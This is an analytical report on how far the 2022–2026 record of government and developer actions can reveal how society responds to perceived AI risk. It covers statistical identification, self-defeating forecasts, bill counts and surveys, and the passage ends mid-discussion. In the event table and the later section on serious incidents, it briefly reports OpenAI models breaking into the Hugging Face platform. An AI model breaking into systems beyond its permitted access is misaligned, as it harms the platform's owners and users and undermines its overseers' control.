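# What four years of evidence can and cannot show about how society responds to AI risk

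## What is a risk response function, and why do AI forecasts need one?

A risk response function describes how much society restricts or slows a technology at each level of perceived risk. Anyone who forecasts whether artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe has to assume something about what governments and companies will do as AI systems come to look more dangerous. That assumption is a risk response function, even if the forecaster never states it.

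The underlying idea is that when danger rises, people notice and some of them act. Most of the direct evidence for AI dates from November 2022, when OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT. Governments and frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) have had four years to react since then, and people who watched the same events disagree about how strongly they did. Matthew Barnett's 2023 essay *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* described clear signs that society would take the problem seriously, while *Won't the situation get better once governments get more involved?*, from the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reported no serious government response as of August 2025.

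### From danger to response

This report distinguishes four things. Actual risk is how likely AI is to do great harm. Perceived risk is how dangerous decision-makers and the public believe AI to be, which may be higher or lower than the actual risk. A response is an action, such as a binding rule, a withheld model or a paused training run, that restrains AI and requires a sacrifice. Speeches and bills require little sacrifice, so they are weaker signs of a response. The effect is how much the response changes the actual risk.

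Alarm about AI may not lead to action, and action may not work. *Risk Awareness Moments*, a post about the points at which concern over AI takes hold in a group, argues that even awareness among people with great influence over policy would not be enough to bring about a given measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) grants that aviation, nuclear energy, medicine and finance all developed standards and regulators for their hazards, but takes this to show only that institutions can improve, not that the safeguards on a particular AI system will be adequate or come in time.

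The record from 2022 to 2026 is mainly evidence about how perceived risk leads to response. Opinion polls and public statements roughly measure perceived risk, and laws and withheld models roughly measure response. Nobody can observe the actual risk from systems that do not exist yet. Since there has been no AI disaster, meaning an event in which AI causes many deaths or comparable damage, there is little evidence of how well the responses so far would have worked against one.

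### A formula with three unknowns

The simplest way to write a response function down is as a straight line:

R = a + bS + cP

R is the strength of the response and S is perceived risk, each on a scale that starts at 0. P is the government's disposition, meaning its readiness to restrain AI for reasons other than perceived risk, such as its general view of regulation. P is 1 for a willing government and 0 for a reluctant one. The constants a, b and c have to be estimated. The constant a is the response when there is no perceived risk and the government is reluctant, b is how much the response grows when perceived risk rises by one point, and c is how much a willing government adds.

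For illustration, suppose a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 2. When perceived risk is 4, a willing government produces a response of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A reluctant government produces a response of 1 + 2 = 3, and reaches 5 only when perceived risk doubles to 8.

This formula is crude because real responses may stay flat for years and then jump, and because a single R combines parliaments, ministries and companies, whose responses often conflict. Even a formula this simple is hard to estimate from a short record.

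Suppose an observer has data from two periods (the numbers are again illustrative). In the first, perceived risk is 2, the government is reluctant and the response is 2. In the second, perceived risk is 6, the government is willing and the response is 6. Calibration means choosing a, b and c so that the formula matches these events. Here are three possible calibrations and what each implies for a future in which perceived risk reaches 10 under a reluctant government.

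| a | b | c | Response in first period | Response in second period | Predicted response at S = 10, P = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

All three fit the past perfectly, but their forecasts differ by a factor of five, so a good fit does not favor any one of them. The data do not identify b, which means they could not single out one value of it even in principle.

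Even a hundred more periods would not help if each of them looked like one of these two. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) makes this point for linear models in political science generally. If the explanatory variables always move together, several slopes can generate the same data, even in an infinite sample. The economist Tjalling Koopmans distinguished this kind of problem, an identification problem, from ordinary statistical uncertainty in 1949. As *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains, statistical uncertainty shrinks as observations accumulate, while an identification problem remains until somebody finds better data. In the example, better data would be a period in which perceived risk was high but the government was reluctant, or perceived risk was low but the government was willing.

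The government's disposition is a confounder because it changes along with perceived risk and also affects the response. An observer who left it out and drew a line through the two periods would get a slope of 1 and attribute the entire rise to worry about AI, even if the third row were true and worry had no effect. Adding P to the formula makes the confounding explicit but does not separate the two effects.

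### What the slope does to a forecast

The probability of an adequate response can matter as much as anything about the technology. Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous AI systems arrive with probability 0.2, that an adequate response always prevents catastrophe, and that catastrophe always follows without one. Two forecasters who agree on every technical question can still reach estimates of catastrophic risk that differ fourfold. If one gives an adequate response a probability of 0.8, the risk is 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04. If the other gives it a probability of 0.2, the risk is 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.16.

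A steep slope makes it more likely that the response will be strong enough by the time the systems are dangerous. If "adequate" means a response of at least 8, only the first row of the table above meets that standard.

Published forecasts have this structure too. In *#72* by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the philosopher Toby Ord splits a 10% risk from AI this century into two parts: about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity and, if they do, only an 80% chance that humanity gets through the transition still in charge of its future. That 80% has to account for how hard the technical problem is, how hard people will try to solve it and whether their efforts will be enough. Ord puts the total existential risk this century (the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) at one in six,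 assuming that people take significant steps to reduce it. Ord thinks the figure would be about twice as high under business as usual.

### Sleepwalk bias

In 2016 Stefan Schubert argued that forecasters tend to assume people will sleepwalk into disaster, and so underestimate how they will respond to a risk. *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk* starts from predictions that failed: Marx's expectation that the ruling classes would do nothing to avert revolution, forecasts of environmental ruin and exhausted resources, and warnings about the Y2K computer bug. Schubert thinks most of these cases could have ended in catastrophe if people had not worked hard to prevent it.

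Schubert offers two causes. First, extending a trend is easier than working out how people will act to stop it. Second, people don't clearly separate predictions (what the speaker would bet on) from warnings (what will happen unless somebody acts). A warning mistaken for a prediction will look too pessimistic afterwards, even if it was correct as a warning.

In terms of the formula, the error is to set b at or near zero. Schubert's argument is a reason to set b higher, but it doesn't establish how much higher. When a reader compared the argument to the cartoonist Scott Adams's "law" that humanity always finds a way around disasters it can see coming slowly, Schubert replied that Adams was making an all-things-considered claim. Sleepwalk bias is a pro tanto consideration, meaning a reason for less pessimism that stronger considerations might outweigh. People who study existential risk may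 also have noticed the bias, and may even have overcorrected for it.

The evidence is also thin for Schubert's claim that, on average, people sleepwalk into disasters less often than others expect. Readers easily listed disasters that people did sleepwalk into, including the First World War and the 2008 financial crisis. These counterexamples don't refute a claim about averages, but a few remembered cases on each side aren't enough to establish an average. One reader pointed out that a real test would need a representative sample of predictions, which is hard to collect.

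Schubert later added a list of conditions that make sleepwalking more likely, which may be more useful for AI. The catastrophe may come too fast for anyone to react. It may be hard to observe, or it may be unclear whether it will happen at all; Schubert's examples are the financial crisis and, possibly, artificial general intelligence. It may be visible but not vivid enough to displace more immediate concerns. Conflict between the parties, or the temptation to leave the work to others, may prevent action, and the problem may prove technically harder than expected. Schubert suspects that forecasters vary their expectations too little depending on whether these conditions hold. If that is right, applying the same correction for sleepwalk bias to every risk would also ignore these differences.

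*Always Account for Adaptation* makes a more recent version of the argument, with a similar limit. It describes its author stocking up on beans in Helsinki in early March 2020, convinced that society would never respond sufficiently to COVID-19. Most societies then responded, many of them aggressively. The essay expects the same of many AI harms, with people dropping whatever becomes unsafe or unreliable, but concedes that adaptation could fail if AI capabilities are secret, concentrated in few hands and very sudden.

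### Warnings that make themselves false

If perceived risk drives the response, then a forecast that raises perceived risk can change the outcome it describes. The 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa is a well-documented example. In September 2014, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) projected that, without further interventions or changes in behavior, Liberia and Sierra Leone would have up to 550,000 reported cases by 20 January 2015, or 1.4 million after correcting for underreporting. Meltzer, Santibanez and colleagues report in *Modeling in Real Time During the Ebola Response* that US officials recommended a rapid increase in aid, partly because of the projection, and that ten countries had supplied about $2.2 billion by March 2015. The worst case did not occur. Stobbe (2014), in *US official drops worst-case Ebola estimate*, reports just over 14,000 cases as of mid-November,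 when the CDC's director abandoned the projection.

The projection of 1.4 million cases was far too high as a prediction, but its lead modeler, Martin Meltzer, had meant it as a warning. "Our forecasts are based on the idea that nothing will change," he said in Scientific American's *Ebola Infections Fewer Than Predicted by Disease Models*. It is less clear how much of the gap between projected and actual cases was due to the response. One analysis that Meltzer and colleagues cite estimates that treatment units, community care and safe burials prevented 9,097 cases between late September and the end of October. Each prevented infection also prevents later ones, so the response eventually prevented more cases than that, but the projection may have been too high even for an epidemic with no response.

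This ambiguity creates a political problem. In *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok observes that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give the prophet afterward. Tabarrok's example is a critic who cited the ozone warnings of the 1980s as predictions of a disaster that never happened. One reason it never happened is the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which governments cut the chemicals responsible.

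It also makes b harder to estimate, because a danger that fades may have been smaller than people feared. Ord's 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, separates these two possibilities for climate change. Emissions are running well below the worst scenario, which Ord credits to human action. Scientists have also narrowed the likely warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C by learning more about how the climate already worked. Both changes lower the estimated risk of extreme warming, but only the lower emissions are evidence that people respond to danger.

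A forecast can be accurate even if it changes the outcome it predicts. In the earlier example, dangerous systems arrive with probability 0.2. Suppose the chance of an adequate response starts at 0.2 and rises by 0.03 for each percentage point of risk that forecasters announce (these numbers are also illustrative). If they announce 20%, the chance of an adequate response is 0.8 and the true risk is 4%. If they announce zero, the chance is 0.2 and the true risk is 16%. If they announce 10%, the chance is 0.5 and the true risk is 10%, so the forecast is accurate.

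The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that public forecasts of the economy could not in general be accurate, for this reason. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, proved that self-consistent forecasts like the 10% exist. Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that forecasters can also find them efficiently without knowing in advance how people will react. But the method relies on feedback from past forecasts, and its error shrinks only over repeated rounds. A hospital predicting heart disease in thousands of patients can get that feedback, but a forecaster of AI catastrophe can't, and so has to know the response function beforehand to find the self-consistent number.

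The accurate announcement is also not the safest one. In the example, falsely announcing a 20% risk leaves the world with a 4% risk, while honestly announcing 10% leaves it with 10%. Schubert suspected that this is why some people predict disasters instead of warning of them. Everyone expects some action to follow, so "disaster unless we act" frightens nobody. *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* proposes giving two conditional forecasts, one for a world that responds and one for a world that does not, which can be both honest and alarming. The post also suggests that some of the wide disagreement about AI risk may come from forecasters who assume different responses without saying so. Conditional forecasts would make those assumptions explicit, but someone would still have to estimate how likely the response is to get a single probability of catastrophe.

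## What happened between 2022 and 2026 that could serve as data?

Estimating a response function requires cases in which perceived risk or the government's disposition changed, and a record of what governments and developers did next. The table lists 20 candidate cases from November 2022 to December 2026. The entries on perceived risk are rough judgments, and a dash means no clear change.

| Date | Event | Perceived risk | Government response | Developer response |
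|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Nov 2022 | China issues rules on deepfakes | — | Binding rules | Compliance required |
| 30 Nov 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | Large rise | EU reworks its draft AI Act | Rivals rush to launch chatbots |
| Aug 2023 | China's rules on generative AI take effect | — | Binding rules | Compliance required |
| Oct 2023 | President Biden signs an order on AI safety | Rise among officials | Developers must share safety test results | Compliance required |
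| Nov 2023 | UK hosts an AI safety summit and sets up a testing institute | Rise among governments | Voluntary testing | Some developers agree to tests before release |
| Aug 2024 | EU AI Act enters into force | — | Binding rules, in stages | Compliance required, in stages |
| Sep 2024 | California's governor vetoes SB 1047, an AI safety bill | — | None | OpenAI, Google and Meta oppose the bill |
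| Nov 2024 | Donald Trump wins the presidency | — | None yet | — |
| 20 Jan 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | — | Duty to share test results ends | Sharing becomes voluntary |
| Sep 2025 | California enacts SB 53 | — | Developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Anthropic supports the bill |
| 11 Dec 2025 | Trump signs an order against state AI laws | — | Federal agencies must challenge such laws | — |
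| Dec 2025 | New York enacts the RAISE Act | — | Duties similar to California's | Compliance required later |
| Apr 2026 | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model that is good at finding security flaws | Large rise, mainly about cyberattacks | Work on a federal order | Anthropic withholds the model from the public |
| 2 Jun 2026 | Trump signs an order on advanced AI | Rise among officials | Voluntary early access for the government | — |
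| 12 Jun 2026 | US puts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Unclear | Foreign nationals lose access until 30 June | Anthropic disables both models for everyone |
| 26 Jun 2026 | OpenAI confirms a limited release of GPT-5.6 | Unclear | Pressure to limit the release | Only vetted customers get early access |
| 21 Jul 2026 | OpenAI reports that its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face | Rise | Bill in Congress | OpenAI tightens controls, which slows its research |
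| 27 Jul 2026 | EU delays part of the AI Act | — | Some rules move to 2027 and 2028 | More time to comply |
| 3 Nov 2026 | Democrats win both houses of Congress | — | None yet | — |
| 2 Dec 2026 | EU bans on sexual deepfakes and AI-made child abuse material start | — | Binding ban | Compliance required |

### Which entries are responses to risk?

Some of these measures look like reactions to ChatGPT but began before it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and China issued its deepfake rules five days before ChatGPT came out. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) reports that ChatGPT caught European policymakers off guard and that they adjusted the Act, adding separate rules for general-purpose models. Those rules treat any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations as a systemic risk, reportedly a compromise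 between factions that wanted 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup>. The general-purpose rules are reasonable evidence of a response to ChatGPT, and much stronger evidence than the rest of the Act.

Chinese rules are binding, so they count as responses. But Chun and colleagues describe keeping AI in line with "core socialist values" as one of Beijing's aims, and a government can pursue that aim however dangerous it thinks AI is. The UK's institute was clearly created for AI safety, but it can only test models, not block them. Developers still use it. For example, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) lists the institute among the bodies that tested the model's safeguards before launch.

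The European delay is partly a retreat, but the postponed rules cover "high-risk" uses that have little to do with catastrophe. Euronews (2025) gives the examples of analysing CVs, evaluating school exams and assessing loan applications. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives one of the reasons for the delay: companies were supposed to have technical standards to follow before the rules applied. The same regulation also made the Act stricter in places. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, describes its two new bans, on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent and on those that generate child sexual abuse material. Recording all this as "Europe became less worried about AI" would be a measurement error.

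The US order of June 2026 is even harder to score. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up a voluntary framework in which developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, and states that nothing in the section creating it authorizes mandatory licensing. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only, and says the administration reportedly finalized it in early August without making it public. If so, outsiders can't fully observe one of the main responses of 2026.

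### Does the usual description still fit?

People often describe the record as containing one salient shock, one US election, a few developers and no serious incident, which was roughly right at the start of 2026. (The 2022 midterms fall outside the record because they took place three weeks before ChatGPT's launch.) By December, only the part about developers was still right without qualification.

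Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April added a second shock to the record. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) explains that the model caused alarm because a tool that helps banks and hospitals find security flaws can also help criminals exploit them. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the European Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had agreed with Anthropic on access to the model. The export controls, the limited release of GPT-5.6 and the Hugging Face breach all came within four months of the Mythos announcement.

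There has also been another national election. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Republicans lost seven or more of their Senate seats and that over 24 House districts changed hands. The new Congress doesn't sit until January 2027, so there is no evidence yet of what it will decide.

Whether there has been a "serious incident" depends on the threshold. OpenAI (2026) called the Hugging Face breach unprecedented, and state legislators soon described recent misbehavior by AI agents as a "warning shot". However, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found no sign of changes to its public models or datasets. It is no longer accurate to say that there has been no serious incident, but there has still been no AI disaster, since no event known by early December 2026 caused many deaths or comparable damage.

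The record includes as few developers as before. In the 2026 rows, every specific act of restraint by a developer came from Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Twenty events are not twenty observations

Most rows of the table are not independent, because whatever pushed one government or company toward its decision also affected the decisions of others. They therefore can't be treated as separate tests of whether danger leads to restraint.

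The US events of 2026 are the clearest case. Binary Breakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) traces the June order to the announcement of Mythos. Trump called off a signing on 21 May, and PBS News' *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026) attributes the postponement to worries about America's technological edge. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model instead of 30. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department restricted models from the company that had announced Mythos. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 two weeks later under pressure from the administration.

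The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the order, the withdrawal of Fable and the limit on GPT-5.6 as parts of one licensing regime. If they are, treating them as three confirmations counts one policy three times. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that officials imposed the export controls to continue a feud with Anthropic over the military use of its systems, rather than because the model seriously frightened them, though allies of the administration have denied this. If that suspicion is right, the export controls are barely evidence about risk.

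Some events also led to others. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, sees the December 2025 order as a reaction to states such as California and Colorado, which had legislated because Congress had not. Congress had considered a ban on state AI regulation earlier that year, but the Senate soundly rejected it. After the order, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against Colorado's law, according to Pillsbury, another law firm. State restrictions and federal opposition to them are therefore parts of a single dispute. If Congress had passed a national law in 2024, both might have been avoided.

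The same few people were also behind many of the decisions. Trump revoked the 2023 order, signed the order against state laws and then signed the June 2026 order, whose review process PPC Land describes as closely mirroring the requirement he had revoked. The California senator Scott Wiener wrote SB 1047 and, after the veto, SB 53. He also signed *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), a September 2026 appeal in which the lawmakers behind the New York, Illinois and California laws ask developers to agree on a verifiable way to pace their work. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, left his post as White House AI czar in March 2026, but the Brennan Center cites reports that he was instrumental in delaying the June order and dropped his opposition once the review period was cut to 30 days. If any of these people had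 held different views, several rows would have changed together.

The EU, China, the UK and the US make their own decisions, so comparing them shows how different institutions react to the same shock. But they all saw ChatGPT in the same month, so the comparison can't show how any of them would have reacted to a larger or smaller shock. They may also copy each other. Chun and colleagues discuss the possibility that the EU's AI Act will become a de facto standard elsewhere, as its data protection law did to some extent.

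Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information is lost when observations come in groups. If there are n observations in groups of m, and the correlation between two observations in the same group is ρ, the effective number of independent observations is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Suppose the 20 events form four groups of five, and ρ is 0.8. The effective number of observations is then 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.8) = 20 / 4.2, or about 4.8. Finding twice as many events in the same four groups would raise it by only about 0.1, to 40 / (1 + 9 × 0.8) = 40 / 8.2, or about 4.9. Adding one new group of five to the original 20 would raise it to 25 / 4.2, or about 6.0.

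The real grouping is a matter of judgment, but a defensible count finds three separate sources of variation:

- ChatGPT's launch, which raised perceived risk almost everywhere.
- The change of US president in January 2025, which altered the federal government's disposition.
- The cyber alarms of 2026, which raised perceived risk again.

The 2026 alarms could be counted as two events, because Mythos and the Hugging Face breach involved different companies, and the first was an announcement while the second was an accident. But both raised concern about the same ability, and both reached the same officials within about three months. The midterms will probably become another useful source of variation. The change of Congress was more like an outside intervention than a consequence of worry about AI, because *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) finds that AI did not decide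 people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

Three sources of variation divide the US federal record into four periods: before ChatGPT, from its launch to the end of 2024, from January 2025 to early 2026, and since April 2026. Even if all four were measured perfectly, estimating the formula's three constants would leave only one observation for checking whether a straight line fits.

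### What changes when the record stops earlier

With so few periods, the date at which an observer stops counting can matter a great deal. Suppose that the US federal government's scores were as follows (the numbers are illustrative). Before ChatGPT, perceived risk was 2 and the response was 1. In 2023 and 2024 they were 5 and 4. In 2025 perceived risk stayed at 5, but the response fell to 1. In 2026 they were 8 and 5. An observer who ignores who governs and fits the best straight line to the data would get these results:

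| Last year in the data | Estimated slope | Predicted response at perceived risk of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1.00 | 9.0 |
| 2025 | 0.50 | 5.0 |
| 2026 | 0.67 | 6.1 |

Adding one year to the record halves the slope, and adding another reverses a third of that drop. The slope can change this much even if society's underlying tendencies stay the same.

The real record can mislead in the same way. Up to the end of 2024, it mostly shows alarm followed by restraint, as with the Biden order, the UK institute and the AI Act. The main exception is the veto of SB 1047. But people who considered politics as well as the trend already expected something different. The day after the 2024 election, Axios (2024) called AI regulation "a long shot" under a Republican Senate.

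A record that stops at the end of 2025 supports different conclusions depending on which governments it covers. Federal and European actions suggested that restraint had been a passing reaction. The US federal government had revoked its main safety requirement and turned against state laws, and the European Commission had proposed delaying parts of the AI Act. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted that December that Congress had passed no legislation to regulate AI. State actions, however, suggested that the response was growing. In the last four months of 2025, California and New York both enacted laws on frontier developers, New York's after Trump had signed the order against such laws.

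Federal policy changed quickly enough to surprise close observers. On 7 May 2026, Loesel (2026) wrote in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* that the administration had taken a hands-off approach since revoking Biden's order. Less than four weeks later, Trump signed the new order. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes a reaction from an opponent of the order who was surprised by how little the administration had weakened the earlier draft. By the second half of June, Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* was describing a system of improvised interventions in particular companies.

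Extending the record through 2026 therefore adds a period of high perceived risk under a government that had been reluctant to regulate, which the earlier example lacked. But December 2026 is an arbitrary place to stop. In late September, News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on AI's gravest risks before the midterms. Since the vote, Hashim has predicted that a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models will pass in the first months of 2027. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026) points out that any bill will have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. By the summer of 2027, the same table might end with the first federal licensing law for AI or with a second major veto.

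## What can one large shock show about how society responds?

ChatGPT's launch raised perceived risk in most countries within the same few months. Researchers can therefore try to estimate the response by comparing measurements from before and after November 2022. Such a before-and-after study has to assume, without being able to observe it, that the measurements would have stayed the same or continued on their earlier trend if ChatGPT had not launched.

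### Bill counts measure attention

The most familiar measurements are counts of bills. The *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), an annual review from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), counted 88 AI-related bills in the US Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023, and gives ChatGPT as a likely reason for the rise. State bills rose faster, but how much faster depends heavily on what counts as an AI bill. Stanford HAI found 61 state bills in 2022 and 150 in 2023, a rise of 146%. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 191 in 2023, up 440% in a year, which implies only about 35 in 2022.

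These numbers are stronger evidence that legislators paid attention to AI than that they restrained it. Most of the bills failed. Congress passed one of the 181, and 14 of the 191 state bills became law. Many would not have restrained developers even if they had passed. One federal bill, the CREATE AI Act, would give researchers more computing power, and another would train federal managers in AI. BCLP's *U.S. state legislative bills on AI* (2023), a law firm's tally, listed only 43 state bills as of June 2023 that would regulate how businesses develop or use AI, and four of those had passed. Legislators' motives also varied. Axios' *States are introducing 50 AI-related bills per week* (2024) traces Tennessee's surge of bills to the local music industry's worries about copyright, and describes state legislators as determined not to repeat their inaction on social media.

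Legislatures around the world discussed AI more in 2023 than in 2022 but passed fewer AI-related laws. Stanford HAI found that mentions of AI in the legislative proceedings of 80 countries rose from 1,247 to 2,175, while the number of AI-related laws passed in 128 countries fell from 39 to 28. Only two of the 28 were mainly about AI. Laws take time to write, so the fall is not evidence that ChatGPT made governments less willing to act. But anyone who measured the response by counting new laws would have seen no response in the first year.

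Before-and-after comparisons can also make ChatGPT look responsible for changes that were already under way. Mentions of AI grew almost tenfold between 2016 and 2023, which implies average growth of about a third per year up to 2022. At that rate, there would have been roughly 1,660 mentions in 2023 without any shock, so only a little over half of that year's rise was above trend.

The congressional calendar also matters. Each Congress lasts two years and its unfinished bills then expire, so members tend to introduce more bills in the first year and pass more in the second. The "before" year, 2022, was the second year of one Congress, and 2023 was the first year of the next, so the count of new bills might have risen in 2023 even if ChatGPT had not been released. The calendar may also help explain why the share of federal AI bills that became law fell from 10% in 2022, according to Stanford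 HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2023), to less than 1% in 2023.

### The survey of local officials

Hatz and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using the nonprofit CivicPulse to survey elected officials from US counties, municipalities and townships with more than 1,000 residents. In spring 2022, before ChatGPT's release, 524 officials completed the survey, and in May and June 2023, 504 did. CivicPulse drew a new random sample for the second wave, so the survey shows how the group's answers changed but not whether any individual changed their mind.

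Officials answered the same questions in both waves. They gave their views on whether the government should regulate AI and whether particular policies would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050. They also predicted AI's effects over that period on matters such as jobs, mental health, surveillance and the chance of a great power war, and its overall effect on the US up to 2100.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 |
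|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI (all officials) | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI (Republicans) | 43% | 68% |
| Government should regulate AI (Democrats) | 75% | 84% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Sampling error can't plausibly explain the 18-point rise in support for regulation, because the margin of error on the difference between two random samples of this size is about six points. A change in party mix can't explain it either, because the second sample had slightly more Republicans, who support regulation less. Support grew faster among Republicans than among Democrats, but that difference was not statistically significant.

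Support for specific policies hardly moved. None of the 15 in the survey, which ranged from stronger antitrust rules to bias audits of hiring software, showed a statistically significant change. This may partly reflect sample size, since each official rated only five policies, leaving about 170 answers per policy in each wave. Officials may also have come to want something done about AI without settling on what.

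The evidence on perceived risk is mixed too. Officials became much more pessimistic about the period up to 2100, but their predictions for 2025 to 2050 did not change significantly when the researchers treated "I don't know" as a neutral answer. When the researchers estimated what people who answered "I don't know" would have said, the 2023 officials were significantly more pessimistic than before about jobs, quality of life, the economy, democracy and misinformation.

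Hatz and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT contributed to the rise in support for regulation, but write that they "cannot rule out other simultaneous influences". Between the two waves, companies also released popular image generators, chatbots from Microsoft and Google, and OpenAI's more capable GPT-4. The study had no comparison group of officials who were unaware of these releases. The results also may not apply to state and federal politicians, who make most of the binding rules. Of the local officials, 57% thought it unlikely that their governments would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, so supporting regulation required no sacrifice from them.

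### One dose, four curves

ChatGPT's launch made AI look more dangerous, but the product was also new, available to anyone with a web browser, and constantly in the news. A legislator who sponsored an AI bill in 2023 may have been reacting to any of these. If public access mattered most, a far more dangerous model that the public cannot use might provoke a much weaker response.

Even if danger had been the only thing that changed, a single jump could not reveal the shape of the response function. Pharmacologists who want a dose-response curve test several doses, because each dose supplies only one point on the curve. Suppose, for illustration, that ChatGPT raised perceived risk from 2 to 5 and the response from 1 to 4. At least four shapes fit:

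- **Proportional:** every extra point of perceived risk adds one point of response.
- **Threshold:** the response stays at 1 until perceived risk reaches 4, then jumps to 4, perhaps because legislatures only have time for the most pressing issues.
- **Leveling off:** the response climbs to 4 by the time perceived risk reaches 3, then stops, perhaps because agencies run out of staff or industry resistance hardens.
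- **A burst that fades:** the response depends on how much perceived risk has just risen, and returns to 1 once people get used to the danger.

The shapes differ in what they predict for situations other than the original jump (these numbers are also illustrative):

| Shape | Risk had risen only to 3 | Risk stays at 5 for two years | Risk then rises to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2 | 4 | 7 |
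| Threshold | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Leveling off | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| A burst that fades | 2, then 1 | 1 | 4, then 1 |

Only a smaller shock would distinguish a threshold response from one that levels off. A long quiet period would show whether the response was a burst that fades, and a larger shock would distinguish a proportional response from the others. Forecasts of catastrophe depend mostly on the last column and on levels of risk beyond it, where the data are least informative.

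State legislatures became more active on AI during 2024 and 2025, the nearest thing to a quiet period. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counted 634 state AI bills and 99 new laws in 2024, then 1,208 bills and 144 laws in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* gives a higher count of 131 state laws for 2024, up from 49 in 2023. But federal policy shifted toward deregulation in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026).

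The federal retreat coincided with a new president, so although it looks like a fading response to the shock, it may have had another cause. AI kept improving and spreading during the growth in the states, so perceived risk probably changed too, which makes that growth weaker evidence against fading. Some state legislatures also meet only every other year and may still have been responding to the events of 2022.

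### Why the p-value cannot fall below 0.125

A more modest goal is to test whether the shock had any effect at all. Suppose an observer divides four years into eight half-years and finds that the response was largest in the one containing the shock. To see whether this could be a coincidence, the observer makes a placebo comparison by pretending that the shock happened in each of the other seven half-years in turn, measuring the response each time and ranking all eight results.

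If the shock had no effect and the half-years were otherwise alike, each would be equally likely to come first. The chance that the shock's half-year comes first by luck is then

1/8 = 0.125

The p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the shock did nothing, is 1/8, or 0.125. It can't go any lower in this test, because the half-year would still rank first out of eight if the number of bills had risen tenfold instead of doubling. Social scientists usually want a p-value of 0.05 or less, which would take at least 20 periods with one shock among them.

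Dividing the same four years into 48 months would lower the minimum to about 0.02, but that figure would be misleading because neighboring months are not independent of each other, just as the 20 events in the earlier table are not. Even half-years are not really comparable, because if attention to AI grows every year, later periods will tend to rank higher with or without a shock. The reasoning may also be circular, since people regard ChatGPT's launch as the great shock partly because so much followed it. Anyone who identifies the shock by looking for the largest response will always find that it ranks first.

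ChatGPT may still have had an effect, and the best evidence that it did comes from tracing particular decisions, such as European negotiators' decision to add rules for general-purpose models after the launch. A well-documented case can establish a cause without a statistical test, but it can't show how much the response grows with each point of perceived risk.

### What more places would add

Adding places might seem to be a way around the shortage of periods. Economists often use a method called difference in differences: they take the change in a place that adopted a policy and subtract the change in places that did not. Conley and Taber, in *Inference with "Difference in Differences" with a Small Number of Policy Changes*, explain why this helps less than it seems to when few places change. With one changed place and many comparison places,

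estimate = true effect + W

W is the noise in the changed place, meaning the average of its random ups and downs after the policy minus their average before it. Adding comparison places averages out the noise in those places but does not change W.

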